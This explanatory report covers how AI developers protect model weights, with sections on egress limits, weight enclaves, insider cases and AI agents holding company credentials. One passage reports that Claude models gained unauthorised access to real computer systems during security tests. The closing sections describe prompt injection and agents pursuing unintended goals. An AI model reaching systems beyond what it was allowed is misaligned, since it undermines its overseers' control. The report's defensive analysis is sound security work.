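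Without a shared vocabulary, one developer might use "full access" to mean a login without filters and another to mean a copy of the weights. An evaluator then can't tell from the term what it has to protect, and a government that requires "appropriate" access hasn't specified how secure that access must be. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes current practice as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies. It reports that about 40 people from AI companies, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity and policy worked on a common baseline.

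RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes three groups that want access to models. Governments want to assess a model before anyone else sees it, independent evaluators want to test its safety and security, and cybersecurity specialists want to use it to find and fix flaws. The specialists need a working model but have no obvious need for its weights. Project Glasswing let its partners use the model without giving them the weights, which is a large part of why the Mythos Preview incident did less lasting damage than the LLaMA leak.

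A common framework would also carry risks. If every developer adopted the same access platform or relied on the same approved evaluator, a single flaw or dishonest employee could expose several companies' unreleased models at once. Developers can agree on rules, such as which kinds of access need which protections, without sharing the systems that enforce them. An evaluator that works for several developers can keep a separate login and separate machines for each, so that someone who steals one client's login doesn't get the others.

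Even a good framework depends on developers closing access when the work ends. If an evaluator needs a powerful login for two weeks but it still works six months later, a thief has much more time to find it. The contractor's login to Mythos Preview was in legitimate use, so an expiry date might not have kept the group out on the first day. But a shorter access period, or restricting the login to approved machines, could have ended the group's access well before a journalist asked about it.

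## Separating the weights from the rest of the company

In the example with 20 suppliers, barriers inside the developer's network cut the chance of losing the weights from 18.2% to about 1%. Security staff call the building of such barriers compartmentalisation. A developer divides its systems, data and permissions so that a breach of one part doesn't open the others, and it keeps the weights in the part that is hardest to reach. It can do several things at once:

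- keep fewer copies, in fewer places
- put the machines that hold them on an isolated network
- let people and programs use the weights only through narrow interfaces, which accept a few kinds of request and can't return the weights themselves
- give the protected part its own administrators and logins
- limit how much data can leave, which is known as an egress limit

Keeping the weights in fewer places reduces the risk of a breach even if nothing else changes. Under the earlier assumption that each place has an independent 1% chance of being breached, going from ten places to three cuts the risk of at least one breach from 9.6% to 3.0%. A busy service still needs many replicas, but it can run them all in the same few places, and a thief who breaches one place gains no more from fifty identical copies than from one.

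Separate logins matter as much as separate networks, because an isolated network gives little protection if an administrator's everyday account can reconnect it. In the Hacktron research, one OpenAI login similarly connected a help forum to private code. RAND's test for independent layers of defence is that each should hold even if all the others have failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and a failure of one counts as a failure of the whole system.

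### From SL1 to SL5

RAND's 2024 report gives example measures for each of its cumulative security levels.

| Level | Where the weights may be | Who or what can reach them | Limit on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly in cloud data centres | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of access | None |
| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops | Relevant employees, from the internal network and with a hardware security key | None, but weights must travel encrypted |
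| SL3 | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | Authorised users, through interfaces that make copying difficult | For some interfaces, such as 1% of the file's size per year |
| SL4 | Setups that are physically separate from other systems | Simple, special-purpose hardware that handles a few kinds of request | For all connections together, such as 5% of the file's size per year, enforced by hardware |
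| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or special devices that can't output the weights | People on site, never alone; outside connections only for essential services | For the isolated network, 50 gigabytes a month, including drives and paper |

The 1% limit at SL3 applies to researchers who run their own code on the weights. The SL4 limit is higher, at 5%, but it covers much more because it applies to everything that leaves the protected setup.

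The biggest change for researchers comes between SL2 and SL3. At SL2 they may copy the weights to another server for an experiment, as long as that server meets the rules. At SL3 they can't make extra copies or read the weight file directly, and a new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

RAND suggests three ways to let researchers keep working at SL3. They can use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes text and returns only the model's answer. They can run any code on a machine with a tight limit on its output. Or they can work freely in an isolated room that nobody may take electronic devices into or out of. Under this proposal, up to 100 people could use the limited machine, up to 50 could use the isolated room and up to 20 could make copies.

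Some of the report's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces make this disagreement less important, because a researcher who can only send questions to a model is much less dangerous than one who can copy its weights.

RAND also suspected in 2024 that a cloud provider's standard service couldn't meet SL4's isolation requirements, though a more specialised one might. If so, developers that rent machines from several providers would have to negotiate a specialised service with each one or keep their most sensitive models away from some of them.

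### How much time an egress limit buys

A weight file is very large, but most of what researchers and users need from a model is small. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. If it covers every connection out of the network, it can leave most ordinary work unaffected while slowing the transfer of stolen weights, even for a thief who has beaten every other defence.

The shortest possible transfer time is the file's size divided by the connection's speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit per second it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

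A thief may not need the whole file, because a compressed copy can still work well and even part of a model may be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to set their limits as if the file were no more than a tenth of its actual size.

| Total outgoing data allowed | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
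| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5 example) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the file a year (SL4 example) | 20 years | 2 years |

The SL5 figure looks looser than the SL4 figure because it also counts drives and documents that people carry out. For a larger model, the SL5 figure would be stricter.

At the faster speeds, the limit helps only if somebody notices the theft in time. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks in total. In six weeks, a thief could take about 450 gigabytes at 1 megabit per second, nearly half of the file, but less than 6 gigabytes at the SL4 rate. A limit that low also protects against a theft that nobody detects, because newer models would probably overtake the stolen one before the copy was complete.

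A developer has to set one output budget for all accounts and sites combined. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might receive 1 gigabyte of output a month. That is 12 gigabytes a year, or more than 1% of a one-terabyte model, and 50 accounts using their full allowance would take out 600 gigabytes a year. Separate limits for each site would add up in the same way.

A public service is harder to restrict because it has to send answers out. Suppose 10,000 people are using a model at the same time, each receiving 50 words a second at 6 bytes a word. The service then sends 3 megabytes a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would get one terabyte out in under four days. A limit of 1 megabit per second would support only about 400 of these users, and the limit in the SL4 example would support five.

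These figures are invented, and a service could send its answers more slowly or compress them. Still, they help explain why RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about egress limits. Some called the limits extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. Each view may be right for some systems. A training cluster has little reason to send much data out, so it can have a very low limit. A popular public service needs a higher one, and has to depend more on interfaces that release only text and on staff who investigate unusual traffic.

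The method also depends on models staying large. At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could copy out a 10-gigabyte model in about 22 hours. RAND warns that the approach may no longer be workable if models that small become dangerous.

An egress limit on a network doesn't stop anyone from carrying a disk out of the building. RAND's SL5 measures therefore allow data to leave the isolated network only on devices that can hold less than a hundredth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that means less than 10 gigabytes. Guards, inspections and disabled ports have to stop people from using anything bigger.

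### Weight enclaves in the SL5 standard

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, turns these ideas into a layout for a whole company. It is mainly for developers whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. The standard assumes that such a model is worth more for the company's own research than as a product. The protected network is therefore for training and internal use, and the public cannot reach any part of it. A developer that also sold access to the same model would have to keep copies elsewhere, with weaker protection.

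The network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can still cover several data centres and offices, and the standard gives an office in San Francisco as an example. The network contains smaller isolated zones called weight enclaves. Any system that needs direct access to the protected weights must be in an enclave, whether it trains, runs or adjusts the model or examines its inner workings.

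Researchers write and try out code in the wider network, where the rules are looser. Before the code can run in an enclave, it has to pass tests and receive a digital signature, and the enclave's machines reject anything unsigned. Nobody can type commands directly into those machines. Experiments designed by a model also run in a confined area of the wider network, away from the weights.

Hardware limits the data that leaves each enclave. The standard gives no single figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model. It does suggest ways to make the available capacity go further:

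- delete the model's working notes and send out only its final answer
- combine many results into a summary before sending them
- send out a short plan for an experiment and let a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out

The wider network's sites can communicate over long distances, but traffic on each link must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different makers. An attacker therefore can't read the traffic by exploiting a flaw in only one maker's product. If the devices fail independently, this reduces the risk in the same way as using two encryption algorithms in the earlier example, which cut it to a hundredth.

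Enclaves can't connect directly to one another, and each has to fit within a single facility. Anything too big for an enclave's egress limit, such as a full set of weights, has to travel on an encrypted drive, which a network limit can't control. The standard reduces the risk with encryption and guards, but it still relies on the people who handle the drives and hold the keys.

The rule would also make it hard to train one model at several sites at once. The FlashNext-RL system described earlier sends out about 260 gigabytes after every training step, which would take about 35 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. All the machines would need to be in the same enclave, unless researchers found a way to train with far fewer exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues mention, speculatively, that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical drives. They also leave open whether anyone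 can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices.

Enclaves still have a single point of failure if they all trust the same key for signing approved code, because a thief who controlled that key could get malicious software into all of them. The egress limit would then be the main remaining obstacle, which is why the standard treats it as the last defence. The standard requires hardware to enforce the limit because malicious software can't raise a limit that is built into the equipment.

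### Why the work has to start years ahead

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, with buildings and chips among the slowest. The task force behind it has set a target of 2028 or 2029, and it also wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated description of the project, puts this period at three to six months. A company can meet that deadline only if the parts that take longest are already in place.

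The buildings would follow much of the standard that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle the agencies' most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling have to form a continuous barrier. Windows are forbidden unless safety rules require them, and shielding has to block the faint radio signals that computers give off. Entrances need two sets of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. All this is much easier to include in a new data centre than to add to one already full of machines.

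Getting suitable chips takes just as long. The standard calls for an AI chip that protects the weights even if a thief controls the rest of the machine. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't fully do this, because their protection depends partly on the machine's main processor. Chip-makers decide on such features early in a design, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that customers who ask for them later can't influence that decision.

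SL5 security, the strongest protection, may already be too late. The standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, SL5 will likely arrive after models can automate AI research. In that case, the models it was designed for would first spend some time in less secure buildings.

### Anthropic's hardening programme

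In May 2025, Anthropic announced early egress limits for the systems that hold its weights. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a much more extensive, company-wide security programme that began in early April. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many AI agents that older access controls were no longer suitable.

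The programme put several kinds of separation in place:

- The computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default.
- Fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.
- Internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate.
- The company retired old configurations and shared internal services.

A developer needs to block traffic by default and also limit its speed. Blocking restricts where data can go, but a thief who finds one permitted connection may be able to send the weights through it at full speed. A speed limit makes the transfer take longer, but without blocking, the thief can send the weights anywhere.

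Identity checks make it harder for a thief to move around inside the network. Without them, a service may accept any request from another machine in the company, so a thief who takes over an unimportant service can use it to reach an important one.

About 150 Anthropic product engineers moved temporarily to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left their usual work on training models, and the product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts still have standing access or how much data can leave its clusters, so outsiders can't measure the improvement, though they can see that the company put substantial other work aside to pursue it.

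The programme did not cover the environments where Anthropic and its partners test models. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access.

Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. One wrong setting was enough to remove that barrier, which is the kind of failure compartmentalisation is supposed to prevent. The admission is about evaluations rather than how the company stores its weights, and Anthropic says that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents.

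Mistakes of this kind may be common. When Anthropic reviewed its recent tests, it found configuration errors that models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. It has since added a monitor that blocks suspicious actions as they happen, and it asks evaluators to confirm before every test that the environment is closed. For weights at SL4, RAND recommends a similar check, in which software inside the protected setup continually tries to copy itself and contact the internet, so that staff learn of an opening before a thief finds it.

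### The cost to research

Dividing a company into compartments makes it slower. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft standard appeared, that the extreme separation typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also doubted that the best engineers would agree to move to remote data centres. She said it was still an open question whether a company could keep running its models for users at all under SL5.

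The draft standard avoids some of this burden by applying its strictest rules only to the systems that use the weights. Engineers can stay in city offices, and most experiments can run outside the enclaves. RAND had similarly noted in 2024 that most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the full weights.

Researchers who study how a model works internally would still lose a lot, because they often need to look at the weights and try out one idea after another. Popular tools for this work give them full access, so those tools fail even the SL3 requirements. In an enclave, changing one line of code would mean waiting for tests and a signature. The standard doesn't estimate how long that would take, and the delay could decide whether companies adopt the standard. Researchers may put up with a wait of minutes, but if approval takes days, they will press for exceptions, and every exception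 is another way to reach the weights.

Companies may also find it difficult to bear these burdens alone. Isolating the weights slows a developer down somewhat, and a competitor that doesn't isolate its own can use the time to get ahead. Thiergart suggested that governments could compensate companies that reach a high security level, for instance with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations.

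### Ideas that don't fit in an enclave

Even a perfect enclave protects only the finished model. The knowledge of how to build it is spread through the company. In RAND's 2026 follow-up report on protecting that knowledge, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for new methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a more efficient way to train a model. With help from 20 experts, they identified 44 ways such insights could get out.

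Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an insight, unlike a model's weights, generally can't be isolated as one file. The same training method may exist in code, an internal document, chat messages and people's heads. An egress limit does little to protect a short insight, because even a connection of 1 megabit per second can transmit a page of notes in a fraction of a second.

The report still makes compartmentalisation its main principle, but its compartments separate people and projects as well as machines. It sets five levels of its own. At the second level, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. At the third, the company defines its compartments and keeps a list of who may enter each one. At the fourth, encryption and the operating system enforce the boundaries, so that even an administrator in one compartment can't read files in another. At the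 fifth, the most sensitive work happens on isolated networks and no employee belongs to more than one compartment.

These rules affect employees' daily lives far more than a weight enclave does. The fourth level sets strict policies on foreign travel, requires reviews of what employees publish, and allows remote work only from approved places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because the restrictions have to cover so much ordinary work. Research also depends on people combining ideas from different projects, but strict compartments are meant to stop most people from seeing more than one project.

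AI assistants could undo much of this separation. If a coding assistant can read the whole company's code, it may reveal one team's methods to employees on other teams who lack permission to see them. The assistant then becomes a single point of failure for every compartment it can read. A company can prevent this by giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it, although that makes it less helpful.

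Weight enclaves are still useful even though secrecy about ideas has limits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. Stolen insights can improve every later model that a rival trains, so in the long run some may be worth more than any one set of weights. But the rival needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use them, whereas someone who steals the weights can run the model straight away.

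## Limiting what one insider can do

Isolated networks and egress limits mostly keep outsiders away from the weights, but some people have to work inside the protected area. An insider is anyone an organisation has given access that outsiders lack. Only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report specialised in insider threats, so the report is probably less reliable on insiders than on network security.

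A malicious insider knowingly uses their access for something the organisation forbids, perhaps for money, a cause or a new employer. A coerced insider does the same under threat, for example to protect a relative. A careless insider means no harm but leaves an opening, like the evaluator who left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. The prospect of prison may deter a malicious insider, but it does little to deter someone who fears for their family and nothing to deter someone who doesn't know they have made a mistake.

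The insider's employer also matters. A developer can interview, train and dismiss its own staff, but it doesn't choose a cloud provider's technicians, who may have physical access to the machines that run its model. Chip-makers' staff rarely go near those machines, but a few control firmware and signing keys that every customer depends on.

### Edward Snowden and the NSA

Edward Snowden worked for a contractor as a system administrator at the NSA in Hawaii. Administrators usually have more access than ordinary users because they maintain the systems. Snowden's job was to move data, and he had access to portable drives to do it, according to *Alexander*, from the US military news service DVIDS. He took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps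 in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The House Intelligence Committee says he started in July 2012.

Edward Snowden had access to far more than his work required. The House Intelligence Committee found that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with electronic surveillance, the subject of his best-known disclosures. He had also searched colleagues' network drives, and the files he took included the answers to a test for an NSA job he wanted. Many people regard him as a whistleblower, but the committee says he did not legally qualify as one because he had not used the official procedures. Whether he was a whistleblower makes little difference to the design of access controls, since a spy could have used the same access.

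The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress in June 2013 that about 1,000 system administrators had authority similar to Edward Snowden's in parts of the agency's network. The Washington Times (2013) reported that most of them were contractors. Alexander also announced that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for administrators.

The NSA drew up 40 security measures in response to the leak and told Congress two years later that it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General then audited seven that dealt with powerful accounts. It judged two effective, two partly in place and three ineffective. The two-person measure was one of the partial ones, and it was narrower than Alexander's announcement suggests. It covered entry to data centres and machine rooms, which doesn't make a second person approve the commands that an administrator types at a desk.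 The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

The NSA lacked the most basic control, a reliable list of who had privileged access. Before the leak, it did not know how many people had administrators' powers or could copy data to portable drives. It no longer had the spreadsheet containing one list, and the other list had become corrupted. After the leak, the agency withdrew some administrators' powers and made them reapply. It reported that it had cut the number of powerful accounts, but it couldn't show auditors the before-and-after figures, and the number rose steadily once people had re-enrolled.

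The NSA replied that it had good reason to hurry, that its progress was "a good news story" and that nobody can eliminate insider risk. The auditors accepted the last point. But the agency had not finished the work after three years, despite a large budget, a famous breach and close attention from Congress. That should lower expectations of what an AI company can do in a few months.

### Linwei Ding and Google

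Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped GPUs run AI programs efficiently. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) says his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about Google's AI data centres, including their hardware, the software that manages them and the models they run. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

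Google did not know that a Chinese start-up had offered him the job of chief technology officer during that period, or that he later founded his own AI company in China.

Google had many of the usual safeguards. It limited these secrets to employees whose work related to them, required a second proof of identity at login, and logged transfers to outside storage services. In early December 2023 it noticed some new uploads and questioned Ding, who signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors as the head of another company. It searched the history of his network activity only then, and discovered earlier uploads that had begun 19 months before.

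The indictment does not identify a missing security control, and prosecutors had reason not to look for one, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable care to protect it. The timeline suggests that nothing stopped Ding from steadily uploading confidential files to a personal account, and that nobody acted on the records of those uploads. If Google had checked his past activity when it first questioned him, it would have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner and had reason to doubt the statement he signed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which was after he signed the statement.

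In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found that the evidence showed at most an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

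On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, so the sentence he received is a better guide to deterrence than the maximum.

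Weights would have been harder to steal in one respect, because a terabyte stands out more in a transfer log than 2,000 pages do. That helps only if someone reads the log or a program automatically blocks the transfer.

### Vetting, temporary access and logging

Vetting means checking people before they get access and at intervals afterwards, because circumstances change. Checks may cover a person's identity, work history, debts and outside jobs. Regular checks might have caught Ding, who had two outside jobs.

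Warning signs are easier to recognise after a theft. The House Intelligence Committee reports that when Snowden worked at the CIA, a supervisor held six counselling sessions with him in about seven months because of his behaviour. He still went on to become an NSA administrator. But many people who clash with their managers never steal anything. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 will turn against the company in a given year, and that a screening method flags 90% of those people and 5% of everyone else. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this section.) In a staff of 200, the method flags about ten innocent people a year and a real thief about once every five and a half years. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely at someone, but on its own it isn't enough to justify dismissing them.

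Temporary access replaces standing access, which a person or program holds all the time. An engineer requests access for a particular task, and the permission expires when the task should be finished. Anthropic moved in this direction in 2026 by cutting standing access. If an engineer needs access for two weeks a year, a login stolen on a random day has about a 4% chance of carrying that access. Temporary access hinders a malicious employee much less, because they can wait for their next approved task, but the request leaves a record of who wanted access and why.

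Logs are useful only if the people recorded in them can't edit them. Administrators are a particular problem, since they often run the system that stores the logs. A developer can send the logs to a separate system with different administrators, and have software raise an alarm when someone copies an unusual amount of data. For weights, the alarm has to arrive before the copy is complete, which is much easier when a low egress limit slows the copying.

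### Requiring a second person

Two-party authorisation requires a second person to approve any sensitive action. If an engineer asks to copy the weights to a new machine, for instance, the system refuses until another engineer has reviewed and approved the request. The rule works against all three kinds of insider. A malicious employee needs an accomplice, a blackmailer has to threaten two people, and a careless employee has a colleague who may notice the mistake.

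To see how much this could help, suppose that each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance of turning in any year. If any one of 200 people can take the weights alone, the yearly risk is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%.

Cutting the group to 20 brings it down to

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%.

If two of those 20 have to act together, the weights are safe in any year in which nobody turns or exactly one person does. The risk is therefore

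1 − 0.999^20 − 20 × 0.001 × 0.999^19 ≈ 0.02%,

or about one in 5,300. Even that assumes that two people who turn in the same year find each other.

| Who can take the weights | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Any one of 200 people | 18% |
| Any one of 20 people | 2.0% |
| Any two of 200 people | 1.7% |
| Any two of 20 people | 0.02% |

If a company can't shorten its list of 200 people with access, requiring a second person to sign off gives it about as much protection as cutting the list to 20. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of betraying the organization, a group the size of the NSA's 1,000 administrators has a 63% chance each year of including at least one who does.

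Vetting also reduces risk by a larger proportion when combined with a two-person rule. If better checks halved each person's chance of turning malicious, the risk from one person acting alone would halve, but the risk from two people acting together would fall to a quarter.

All this depends on the second person checking each request. Suppose busy approvers approve one request in ten without reading it. If one of the 20 turns and makes a single attempt, it then has about a 10% chance of success, which raises the yearly risk from 0.02% to about 0.2%. Requests therefore have to be rare enough for approvers to read each one. The second person should also come from another team, because a subordinate may not feel able to refuse the boss.

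### Splitting a key among several people

A company can enforce the same idea mathematically by splitting a secret key into *n* shares, each held by a different person. Any *k* of the holders can rebuild the key together, but fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979.

For *k* = 2 it needs only a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. Three holders each receive one point on it:

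- the first gets *x* = 1, *y* = 12
- the second gets *x* = 2, *y* = 17
- the third gets *x* = 3, *y* = 22

Any two points determine the line. Between the first and third holders' points, *y* rises by 10 over two steps, so the slope is 5 and the line starts at 12 − 5 = 7. A holder with only one point can draw a line through it from any starting value, so one share doesn't narrow down the secret. Real systems make this exactly true by using very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. To require three holders, the scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. To require *k* holders, it uses a curve whose formula has powers of *x* up to *k* − 1.

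The choice of *k* balances the risk of theft against the risk of losing access to the key. The table assumes five holders, each with a 0.1% chance per year of betraying the company and a 5% chance of being unreachable when the company needs the key.

| Holders needed | Chance that enough of them turn in a year | Chance that the company can't use the key when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.5% | 1 in 3 million |
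| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in a quadrillion | 23% |

The smallest figures show why a middle value such as three of five is attractive, but they are unreliable as forecasts because any common cause of failure would far outweigh them.

When the holders of a split key combine their shares, whoever controls the machine they use can copy the full key. Some signature methods avoid this by letting each holder produce part of a signature on their own device, so the full key never exists in one place.

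Key splitting also suits rare actions better than routine ones. A busy service starts new replicas in seconds, at any hour, and can't wait for three people to approve each one, so the machines that run the model need an automatic key service. The operator can still require several people to approve rarer actions, such as changing the rules for releasing keys, signing code for a weight enclave or unlocking a drive that holds a full copy of the weights.

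### When one administrator can approve everything

A two-person approval rule is only as secure as the system that records the approvals. Suppose five administrators maintain that system, any of them could enter a false approval, and each has the same 0.1% yearly chance of turning. The risk from the 20 engineers is still 0.02%, but the administrators add 0.5%. The total risk is then nearly 28 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the administrators, whom the rule doesn't cover.

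If a request needs two approvers and both log in through the same sign-on service, an administrator who can reset passwords could reset both of theirs and give both approvals alone. In the Hacktron research, a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on gave access to several people's accounts at once. An outsider with that kind of access wouldn't need to recruit an insider.

A developer can apply the two-person rule to the approval system itself, so that changing its code, its list of approvers or its logs takes two people. The developer can also give each approver a physical security key that no administrator can reset alone. Some group will still control the last layer, so the aim is to keep that group small and make its actions slow and visible.

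Colleagues may also collude because they share a grievance or a financial interest, and an intelligence service that has recruited one engineer can ask for introductions to others. Using an approver from a different department, or from a different organisation for the most serious actions, makes collusion less likely.

### The dispute over "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to stronger security as its models become more capable. The policy's ASL-3 standard, under which Anthropic announced its egress limits in 2025, calls for strong protection against most attackers who try to steal weights. The standard left out "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who had "persistent access" to "systems that process model weights" or could request time-limited access.

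Critics asked whether the definition covered staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. Some of these staff can physically reach the machines, and their employers compete with Anthropic. If the definition covered them, the exclusion meant that the standard did not require protection against many outsiders with a motive to steal. If it did not, Anthropic was promising strong protection against them, which the critics doubted it had. In that case, they argued, the company was breaking its own policy.

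An Anthropic employee replied, speaking personally. He took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and he did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had it. On his reading, the standard therefore covered partner staff who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them. He wasn't responsible for the judgement, didn't know all the details and, even after asking around, couldn't say why the policy was worded as it was. He also said that leaving a group out of the standard didn't mean Anthropic would be unconcerned if one of its members stole the weights.

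The critics' wider reading fits the policy's published wording better, though the reply makes clear what the employee thought the policy meant. A technician who can log in to a machine that runs the model has access to a system that processes weights, even without authorisation to read the weights.

The other half of the argument is about what a person in a data centre can do. Defenders of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff no way to log in and access customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critics answered that such reviews don't cover someone with unlimited access to the hardware, and that a moderately skilled team with that access could get the weights.

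The 2025 attacks on confidential computing give some support to the critics' answer, but the researchers who carried them out worked undisturbed on their own machines. A technician would have to carry out the attack in a guarded building, under cameras, on the right machine, and probably with a manager's help. How hard that is depends on each provider's guards and procedures, which are not public. A clearer policy would name the groups it refers to and state, for each, whether the company claims it can stop them.

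### AI agents with company credentials

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as editing code or starting an experiment. To work inside a company, it needs credentials, which in practice make it an insider. Anthropic replaced its older access controls partly because the number of agents was growing.

The three kinds of human insider have rough counterparts among AI agents. A careless agent can misread an instruction and open a connection that should stay closed. Outsiders can manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. An agent may also work towards a goal that its developer didn't intend, in which case its user's good intentions offer no protection.

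A company can run far more agent sessions than it has employees, so even very rare misbehaviour becomes likely over time. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and one session in a million tries to do something seriously forbidden. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 97%. No realistic amount of testing would bring the rate low enough for the company to rely on good behaviour alone, so the agent's permissions have to limit the damage.

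Using AI agents as approvers also weakens two-party authorisation. If two people each have an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous request, both will approve it one time in a million. Two agents that run on the same model may miss the same problems, and a hidden instruction that fools one will probably fool the other. If each agent also has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that both fail could be close to 0.1%, the same as with a single approver. A second agent built on a different company's model would be more independent, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

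In some ways AI agents are easier to control than people. A company can record everything an agent does, limit its permissions to a single task and cut its access partway through, all of which an employee would object to. Each agent should have its own identity. If it uses an employee's login, it can reach everything the employee can, and no one can tell from the log which of the two acted.

A developer can require a person to approve any action that could expose the weights, no matter how many AI agents have already approved it. But agents can produce requests much faster than anyone can read them, and a reviewer with hundreds in the queue will start to approve them unread. The developer therefore has to keep the list of actions that need approval short and block other dangerous actions outright.

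## How well AI developers are protected now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle level of RAND's scale. A company at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs, but not skilled hackers who work for a government. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), and Reuters could not independently verify the story.

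Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, gave a similar judgement on the record, saying that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable because an outsider can't easily check much of SL3, including how many copies of a weight file exist, how much data can leave a cluster and whether approvers read the requests they approve. But RAND may have overlooked gaps as well as defences, so the assessments could be wrong in either direction.

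A company rated "at or just below" SL3 could fall short because it lacks a minor procedure or, more seriously, because a forgotten copy of the weights is on a poorly protected server. The reported ratings cover only two companies, so they don't show whether Google, Meta or xAI is better protected.

### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 with an appendix on model weights. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed its protections to defend against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The summary says that sophisticated insiders are out of scope, as are states that attack through new combinations of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

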